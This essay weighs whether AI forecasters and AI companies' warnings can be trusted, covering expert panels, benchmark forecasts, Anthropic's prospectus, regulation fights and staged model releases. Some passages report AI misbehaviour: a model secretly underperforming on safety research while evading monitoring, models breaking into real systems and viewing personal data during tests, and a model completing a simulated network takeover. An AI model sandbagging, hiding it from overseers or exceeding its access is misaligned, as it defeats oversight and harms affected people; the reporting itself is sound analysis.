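Among the tests, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, by 20 percentage points. A few dozen respondents had explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely mistakes in their explanations. Some said the tasks were hard without working out where the existing trend led. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but the companies did publish them. These respondents were trying to account for the companies' interests, and assumed that companies gain by playing down danger.

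Revenue was a bigger surprise. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used an old number for OpenAI and should have been about $6.4 billion. But revenue also grew almost fivefold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the answer, compared with 70% for Cybench and 87% for SWE-Bench Verified. The forecasters were therefore overconfident about revenue and Cybench, and slightly too cautious about SWE-Bench Verified.

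People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast scores on the five tests about as accurately as people who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Accuracy in forecasting next year's test scores is therefore little help in deciding whose date for human-level machines to believe. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

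### Industry and academic experts on the same panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel of 339 experts who have answered roughly monthly surveys about AI since June 2025. The panel includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. This is close to asking vendors and disinterested experts the same questions, which nobody seems to have done in security. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year's participation and can win prizes for accuracy.

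The four groups gave nearly the same forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Murphy and colleagues found no evidence for the common belief that AI company staff expect faster progress than other people do.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of the top AI developers made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who took part, and those who did not take part may have had different views. With groups of about 76, the survey would also often fail to detect a difference between groups smaller than half a standard deviation.

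The survey also measures private belief. An employee with shares in an AI company has a reason to talk up AI in public, but little reason to do so in a questionnaire that pays for accuracy. The result is therefore some evidence that sincere opinions in industry and academia do not differ greatly, but almost no evidence about how much people exaggerate in public.

The panel's timelines are clearly longer than those of the companies' leaders, whom Murphy and colleagues describe as predicting human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's middle estimate for the date was 2050. The panel's definition is demanding,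 since the system must beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost.

The Forecasting Research Institute's first report overstated how precisely it had measured the gap. It said the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning AI that matches or beats the best humans in most fields. But the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose the word "rapid" in 2030. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid", would have answered 20%. Readers pointed this out in comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the Institute corrected the report.

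### The panel's forecasts so far

The panel's forecasts of test scores have been too low. In mid-2025 the median expert expected AI to score 31% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The general public expected only 50% by 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the actual score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, which passed the experts' 2030 forecast more than four years early.

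AI Digest's mostly junior respondents forecast 40% for the end of 2025, months before the panel's eminent experts forecast 31%. The AI Digest respondents had some luck with the starting figure, because they saw OpenAI's own score of 24%, while the panel saw Epoch AI's lower measurement of 19%.

Two other forecasts looked too low even sooner. In a survey in late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set apparently had 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours,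 succeeding four times out of five. The best figure rose from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.1 hours before it closed.

Todd, a panel member who made similar errors, partly blames the habit of extrapolating in a straight line. The top FrontierMath score rose from 1% to 29% between June 2024 and August 2025, or two points a month. At that pace, it would have reached 37% at the end of 2025, which was nearly right, but only 55% in September 2026. Todd argues that going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so steady progress looks slow at first.

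Researchers who publish on AI have also been slow to change their forecasts. In surveys, their median date for human-level AI went from 2061, in a study published in 2018, to 2047 in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether they were responding to evidence or following the old habit of putting AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 estimate put it 24 years away, as did the panel's estimate of 2050 three years later.

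### How much to trust Demis Hassabis

To answer one of the panel's questions, forecasters had to decide how much to trust a claim by an interested party. The question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics. In January 2025, Hassabis had said that DeepMind was close to solving one and might do so within a year and a half.

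Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, said Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast more than anything else. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says he had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating or "a serious person". He gave a 40% chance by 2030, while the medians for experts and superforecasters were both about 20%. Some panellists had mentioned the statement and dismissed it as corporate talk.

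According to Todd, AI solved one of the problems in September 2026. Hassabis's forecast was only about two months too early, though the solution came from OpenAI. The median researcher in a December 2024 survey had expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that as late as the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year.

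The panel's low numbers may partly reflect the question's rules. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication to do so. Mayland's 2% for the end of 2027 will therefore probably score well, although AI solved the problem more than a year before that date.

Todd suggests that anyone who had read company leaders' six-month forecasts as six to 18 months would have done well over the past year and a half. This adjustment fits Amodei's forecast about code so far, but it would not have helped with Musk's robotaxis. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his reputation benefits when progress is fast, but most of the mistakes he lists are his own forecasts that were too slow.

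### What a low score in 2025 was worth

Some panellists who doubted that AI would help with a Millennium Prize Problem pointed to its scores of under 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems take experts weeks or months. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025. By September 2026 it had risen to 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

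The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These two rises are among the steepest, and progress on SWE-Bench Verified fell short of expectations. Still, it was very risky to assume from a very low score in 2025 that AI would stay bad at something.

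High scores can also mislead. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. Models can sometimes guess a FrontierMath answer from an informal argument without proving it. And a test doesn't measure whether customers trust a product, regulators allow it or a company reorganises itself to use it. Because of such obstacles, Mayland expected driverless cars to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert forecast about 7%.

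Outsiders have done better on the wider economy than on test scores. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. But they again underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

### Believers who join AI companies

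If AI company staff do expect faster progress than outsiders do, they may have held that view before they had a financial stake in it, as the companies' founders did.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and 200 of them expect AGI by 2030. AI companies hire 30% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800. Now 60% of the companies' researchers expect AGI by 2030, compared with 16% of the 900 outside. This gap appears even though nobody has changed their mind or said anything insincere. Hiring has also made the outsiders more sceptical than the field as a whole, so they are not a neutral standard for judging the insiders.

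The best way to tell whether selection or pay explains employees' early forecasts would be to collect forecasts from the same people before they join a company, while they work there and after they leave. If selection is the cause, their dates for AGI will already be early when they apply. If pay is the cause, the dates should become earlier after they join and later once they have left and sold their shares. Applicants whom the company narrowly rejected would make a good comparison group, since they probably started with similar beliefs.

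New employees also learn things that outsiders don't know, which could change their forecasts for a good reason. Short-term questions would help distinguish this from bias, because inside knowledge should make an employee's forecasts of next year's results more accurate, while a wish for the share price to rise should only make them higher.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could supply some of this evidence, because it surveys the same people over three years. But it has only 20 members from the five leading companies, and few of them will change jobs in that time. An AI company could learn more by surveying its staff anonymously, with prizes for accuracy, and publishing the results beside its chief executive's forecasts. A large difference between the two would suggest that the chief executive was exaggerating, or was at least unusually optimistic.

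### What outsiders have to lose

Many people outside the companies have past statements to defend. An economist who has called AI overrated for years, or a campaigner who has warned of AGI by 2030, would lose face if proved wrong. Funders matter too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for work on AI risk, helped fund the expert panel. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about that risk, made up 14% of those invited to the panel but 28% of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight to correct for this, the overall results hardly changed.

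Forecasters have a stake in whether AI can replace them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that a Forecasting Research Institute summary of when AI would overtake them differed greatly from the full report. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but withdrew that view a year later. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he also discloses working with a company that builds AI forecasters. He had some reason not to admit the mistake, but his new view favors that company's business.

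Claims about how well AI systems forecast are easy to test, because people and AI systems can answer the same questions. In the summer 2026 round on Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculates that a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time if the two groups were equally good.

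## AI companies' warnings about their own products

AI companies' leaders and staff also forecast disasters, and critics say these warnings are advertising. The dispute grew much louder in autumn 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

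Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to act as its developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan" for aligning AI far more capable than people.

Coxon had written that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) answered that a sincere warning can still be advertising, because investors and customers will assume that a technology able to end civilisation can also handle office work. Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) argued that stories about AI agents escaping attract press coverage and impress investors. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) called the warnings "criti-hype", a word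 the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

Serazio and Seymour both accept that the speakers may mean what they say. They mainly argue that the warnings could help sell AI, even if nobody intended that. A claim about motive is stronger because it implies that the companies would warn less if they didn't benefit from it. Critics have proposed that the companies warn in order to attract investors, get rules that burden rivals, or avoid liability. The companies say they warn because they believe the danger is real. These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

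### Whether danger attracts investors

If companies warn in order to raise money, their warnings should come when they need it and be strongest where investors will hear them. The timing partly fits. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed draft papers to sell shares to the public. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for share offerings in about the same fortnight.

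But the warnings predate the public offerings. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. He gave that range on a podcast in 2023, though for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", including through misuse and war. The public offering can't have prompted an estimate he gave three years earlier, although Anthropic was already raising billions privately by then.

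Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to give investors before selling shares, is a better test. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages were about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

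The State of AI, a news site, argued before the filing that Anthropic had risked little by talking about extinction until its officers and directors had to sign a statement of the risks. Signing mainly discourages a company from hiding dangers, because shareholders can sue over a danger it hid but are unlikely to sue because a danger it described never materialized. A prospectus is therefore fairly good evidence that a company isn't hiding what it fears, but poor evidence that it isn't exaggerating.

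Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes extinction risk very seriously, thought the same prospectus was too mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He and the journalists can both be right, since the document was more alarming than most prospectuses but calmer than what Amodei and Hubinger had said in public.

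Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that stock analysts told different audiences different things, and the same comparison can be made between Anthropic's public warnings and its prospectus. Anthropic stressed danger less in the prospectus, which was written for investors. This suggests that its lawyers and bankers expected the subject to put investors off, since a company that thought danger attracted investors should have stressed it most there. The comparison isn't conclusive, because investors had already heard the public warnings, and Anthropic could benefit from those while keeping the prospectus sober.

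Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the company's warnings. Anthropic raised $81 billion and the share price rose 17% on the first day, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). That valued the company at $1.75 trillion, according to Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The warnings did not deter investors, but they may not have attracted them either, since Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone was reason enough to buy.

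The movement of a company's share price on a day when danger is the main news would be better evidence. The nearest case so far is 30 November, when Amodei published an essay calling for legal limits on AI development and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That rise added roughly $130 billion to the company's market value. But the price had been volatile and had fallen below the offer price the week before, and the essay contained much besides warnings.

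### Rules that burden rivals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legally requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly an employee's access. Companies would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called this "regulatory capture" (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, 2026), meaning that Anthropic wants regulation to protect it from competition.

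If Sacks is right, Anthropic should support laws that cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic, and oppose laws that would hurt it. These are the two big companies' positions on three state bills:

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024): safety duties for the largest models, backed by lawsuits | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed |
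| California SB 53 (2025): publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Supported | Wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026): limit developers' liability for mass deaths and other huge losses | Opposed | Supported |

Anthropic backed SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which makes it less likely that it wanted to crush start-ups. But its support also fits the capture theory, because Anthropic already published safety plans and the law added little to its burden. In 2024 Anthropic also asked California to drop the power to sue companies before any harm had happened, a change that would have helped Anthropic as much as any other developer.

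Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls, which make it harder for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips. This is the policy that most clearly burdens Anthropic's rivals, some of which are Chinese, and it costs Anthropic almost nothing. Sacks's charge doesn't depend on this policy, and many people with no shares in an AI company also support it.

The waiting period is harder to classify. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, so a compulsory wait would slow the part of the business that matters most. It would also stop competitors from overtaking Anthropic while it waited. Both a company that sincerely feared the technology and one that wanted to protect its position would want a rule that binds everyone. The heads of several other AI companies backed Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, which makes it less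 likely that the plan is aimed at them. Smaller companies could still complain that the big ones had agreed among themselves.

Amodei's proposals don't include the rule that would hurt Anthropic most, a pause in AI development. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, thinks companies should pause as soon as possible. Many people with no commercial stake also oppose a pause, but Amodei's position is convenient for Anthropic because it lets the company keep its business running.

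### Protection from liability

Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI researcher, sees the warnings as "an attempt to shirk responsibility", according to SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026). If people think of AI as an independent creature, they may blame it for harm instead of the company that built it. If that is the motive, companies that issue warnings would be expected to seek protection from lawsuits too.

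OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to limit AI developers' liability for disasters. Wired reported in April 2026 that the bill would protect a developer that had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic, which warns about AI at least as forcefully as OpenAI, opposed the bill. A desire to limit liability therefore fits OpenAI's conduct much better than Anthropic's.

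Warning can also make a company's legal position worse. Someone suing for negligence usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a company whose head of alignment has publicly put the chance of a disaster at 10% will find it hard to argue that it was unforeseeable. Warnings in a prospectus, however, protect the company from lawsuits by its own shareholders if the harm occurs. Anthropic told its shareholders that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to Nolan.

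### Whether they believe it

If people sincerely believe a warning, we would expect them to have held that view before they could profit from it, to say the same thing in private, and to give something up for it. The founders of these companies were worried early. Fear of uncontrolled AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, as Seymour concedes. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, though the paper's main example was a cleaning robot and it did not forecast extinction.

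Warning about AI could already help a founder raise money in 2015, since Elon Musk funded OpenAI partly because he shared the fear. Founders came to hold the belief and a commercial stake at almost the same time. Amodei's belief in the danger probably helped lead him to acquire his stake, as Shane Legg's belief in his predicted date for AGI probably did for him.

Lawsuits have made some private emails public. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. AI companies now say something similar in public. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". He seems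 to have been sincere about the danger, but OpenAI's public enthusiasm for openness was partly a way of hiring people.

Coxon is a useful witness because he has left. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of AI companies, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that the extinction scenario is a fantasy, but he still thinks Coxon is in a position to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly believe. Because Marcus gains nothing by conceding this, his concession is better evidence that the belief is sincere than the companies' own assurances are, though it doesn't show whether the belief is correct.

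Critics often ask why anyone who feared extinction would keep building AI. The companies answer that somebody will build it, so it had better be someone careful. That makes their behaviour consistent with sincere belief, but it also justifies continuing work in which they have a commercial stake.

### Reasons to play danger down

Most companies with a dangerous product say that it is safe, because frightened customers may not buy it and frightened politicians may regulate it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit could make some investors value the shares less. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that, once the company was listed, analysts might punish it for caution whenever OpenAI released something stronger. The mild wording that Mowshowitz found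 in the prospectus fits well with a motive to play down risk.

Some of the most vocal people who dismiss these warnings also have a stake in the outcome. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, called talk of extinction "complete nonsense" (Direct Message News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'*, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, and a slowdown would reduce its sales. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also rejected Coxon's warning. At the time, the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and wanted fewer limits on military uses of AI.

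### What the speakers gave up

A costly signal is an action that backs up a statement and that someone who didn't believe the statement would be unlikely to take. These are the main candidates:

| Action | What it cost | Why the cost may be smaller than it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon resigns, September 2026 | His job and his Anthropic shares | He kept his OpenAI shares and became famous |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Government business and some private customers | The refusal won it admirers and app downloads |
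| Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Research continued, and outsiders can't check the original schedule |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for capabilities research | Slower progress after each new model | It is an experiment that the company can end |

Coxon's case is the clearest. He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees have to stay six months before they own any shares, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He would have gained financially by waiting two more months, especially with a record share sale coming. His OpenAI shares complicate this a little, since they would gain value from hype about AI and lose value in a slowdown. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, which someone trying to damage a former employer would not volunteer.

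Anthropic lost more money in its dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. This shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue on principle, but a company could do that and still exaggerate the risk of extinction.

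### Six weeks, or two to three days

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. No incident prompted the delay. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

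The AI Futures Project put the delay into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two to three days later, though the project thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the January run can presumably start with better methods than a November run could. The project estimates a larger effect from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

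The project wants a much longer slowdown, so it has a reason to make Anthropic's look small. But it has put its model online, where anyone can change the assumptions.

The two-to-three-day estimate measures how much the delay benefits the world, but whether the delay is a costly signal depends on how much it costs the company. A company might lose customers to a rival during those six weeks without making anyone safer. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the cost. Its revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter comes to about $7.8 billion over six weeks. If releasing the next model late loses a tenth of that, the delay costs roughly $0.8 billion, less than 1% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company has on hand. The cost would be far higher if a competitor used the time to take a lasting lead.

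Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November. Large training runs often slip for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, and a company gives up nothing by announcing a delay that was going to happen anyway. The evaluators whom Anthropic now lets work inside the company could settle this by reporting what the schedule was before the decision to delay.

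The timing weakens the signal a little more, because Amodei announced the delay eleven days after the shares began trading, when Anthropic already had the $81 billion. But Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, and a month later it slowed down alone for six weeks. The delay is therefore some evidence of sincerity, but much weaker evidence than Coxon's resignation.

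### Findings that embarrass the company

Companies also publish bad news about their own models. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then viewed someone's personal information. Kirsten Korosec, a TechCrunch editor, argued that such a story can still serve as marketing, because a model that breaks into real systems is obviously capable. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the discussion in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that recent incidents, such as an internal OpenAI model attacking the AI company Hugging Face, looked like signs that companies don't fully control their models rather than polished publicity.

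*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published on 4 November 2026, is harder to explain with the theory. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when described as research to make AI more capable. The previous model had shown almost no gap. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the problem, and the company couldn't find the exact cause.

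This result would be hard to use as an advertisement. Customers pay for agents that do the work they are given, but here the newest model secretly did less of it, and the company's safeguards failed to notice. A marketing department that wanted a frightening story would choose one in which the model does the task too well, although a model with ethical doubts could be presented as impressively human.

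OpenAI may have had other reasons to publish, such as wanting a reputation for candour or fearing a leak of the result. Companies may also publish only their least damaging findings, which would make the published findings too reassuring overall.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

Some warnings are old enough to check against what happened. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text it was given. The company said in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* that it would not release the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news, impersonation and automated spam. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

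Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and it did have something to gain. It was still a non-profit in February 2019, but it announced a for-profit arm in March and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so the argument about his motives is at least seven years old.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two computer science graduates had built and published their own version, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing. No surge of fake news had followed. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version OpenAI had released in August, rating it 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72.

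GPT-2 turned out not to be dangerous. OpenAI had said only that people could misuse it, and had called the staged release an experiment, so the prediction was too vague to be clearly wrong. The kinds of misuse it listed became common within a few years, but with much better models. The warning was roughly right about the technology but wrong about GPT-2, and warnings about a specific product are the kind that make a company's new release look special.

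There is little reason to credit the delay with preventing harm, because anyone could have used the graduates' copy from August, and apparently few people used it for anything bad.

### A hacking claim that an outsider checked

Anthropic's similar announcement about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 reminded many people of GPT-2. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave about fifty organisations access so they could repair their systems, and withheld the model from everyone else.

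This time a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, had access to the model and could test the claim within days. It published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). On expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. The Institute also ran it through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full control, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, completing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, also Anthropic's, completed 16.

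The Institute's testing confirms that Mythos was much better at hacking than the models before it. It doesn't fully confirm the danger, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute said it couldn't be sure that Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. It also didn't check the separate claim about thousands of software flaws.

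A few weeks later the Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released to customers with safeguards. The model finished the same simulation in two of ten attempts. As with GPT-2, others caught up before the company's caution could achieve much, but in 2026 an outside test showed that the ability was real.

Outsiders can run such a test because hacking ability exists now. Hubinger's 10% estimate concerns something that has never happened. Amodei's September warning falls between the two. According to Ortutay, Amodei warned that in six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. That period ends in September 2027, and testers could measure parts of this ability before then.

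### A motive for either answer

Dismissing the warnings as marketing doesn't show whether they are true, because a commercial motive could also explain the opposite claim. If Anthropic says that AI is dangerous, a critic can say it wants to impress investors, and if it says that AI is safe, the critic can say it wants to reassure customers. Critics could dismiss claims by campaigners, regulators and chip makers in the same way.

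The objection is right about arguments that stop once they have found a motive. It applies equally to the companies' defenders, who often say that no business would criticize its own product unless it had to. Their argument treats every warning as a statement against interest, meaning one that would harm the speaker if people believed it. But a warning that also advertises the product's power may do the company no harm. Hubinger's post contained both kinds of statement. The claim that AI could kill everyone might make Anthropic's technology sound powerful, but the claim that Anthropic has no plan for controlling it makes the company sound unprepared, and it is hard to see how that would help sales.

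The objection is weaker when a proposed motive leads to specific predictions. Under the investor theory, Anthropic's prospectus should have been more alarming than it was. Under the liability theory, both companies should have supported the Illinois bill, but OpenAI did and Anthropic did not. Either result could have gone the other way, so these were real but small tests.

A company's motives also predict which dangers it will talk about. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for a group that campaigns against AI companies, suspects that talk of catastrophe hides everyday harms such as copyright theft and environmental damage. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), opens its discussion of risk with loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. That list omits copyright and data centres' energy use, although both are already problems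 and could cost Anthropic money. Economic disruption fits Jones's theory poorly, since voters are likely to resent a company that threatens their jobs. But the list resembles the security vendors' yearly predictions, in which the choice of subjects was also the clearest sign of commercial interest.

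## Safety groups, testing firms, investors and sceptics

Other groups besides AI companies gain from being believed about AI. Campaigners need donors, testers need access to the models they test, investors need prices to rise, and sceptics have a reputation for scepticism to protect. Anyone can find a motive for whatever these groups or the companies say, so it is more useful to ask what their income depends on and how their forecasts turned out.

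### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. During 2027, AI takes over the company's programming work and then becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher.

The scenario contains many dated predictions, and AI Futures Project, which wrote it, has graded the first batch. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group scored each of 15 numerical predictions by how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. It averaged the scores within categories, such as computing power, and then across categories. A plain average would have been 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions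 concerned computing power, which the group thought deserved less weight. The method it chose made its scenario look less accurate, and Kaspersky and Forrester seldom made that kind of choice about their own forecasts.

The table gives some of the predictions, including three for 2026 that the authors had not yet graded:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
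| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, 2026 | $55 billion | $67 billion (Anthropic, third quarter) |
| Leading company's value, 2026 | $2.5 trillion | $1.75 trillion (Anthropic, first day of trading) |
| Length of coding task AI completes four times out of five, end of 2026 | About three working weeks | 3.1 hours in spring 2026 |

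The scenario's revenue forecasts have been accurate, but its forecasts for company values have been too early. The spring result would have to double more than five times by the end of December to match the coding figure, which comes from the model behind the scenario.

The grade for the prediction about coding tasks in 2025 depends on which version is used. The authors had published a graph with an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace on that graph but 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their model, and they reported both numbers. A rule fixed in advance would use the graph, since that is what readers saw.

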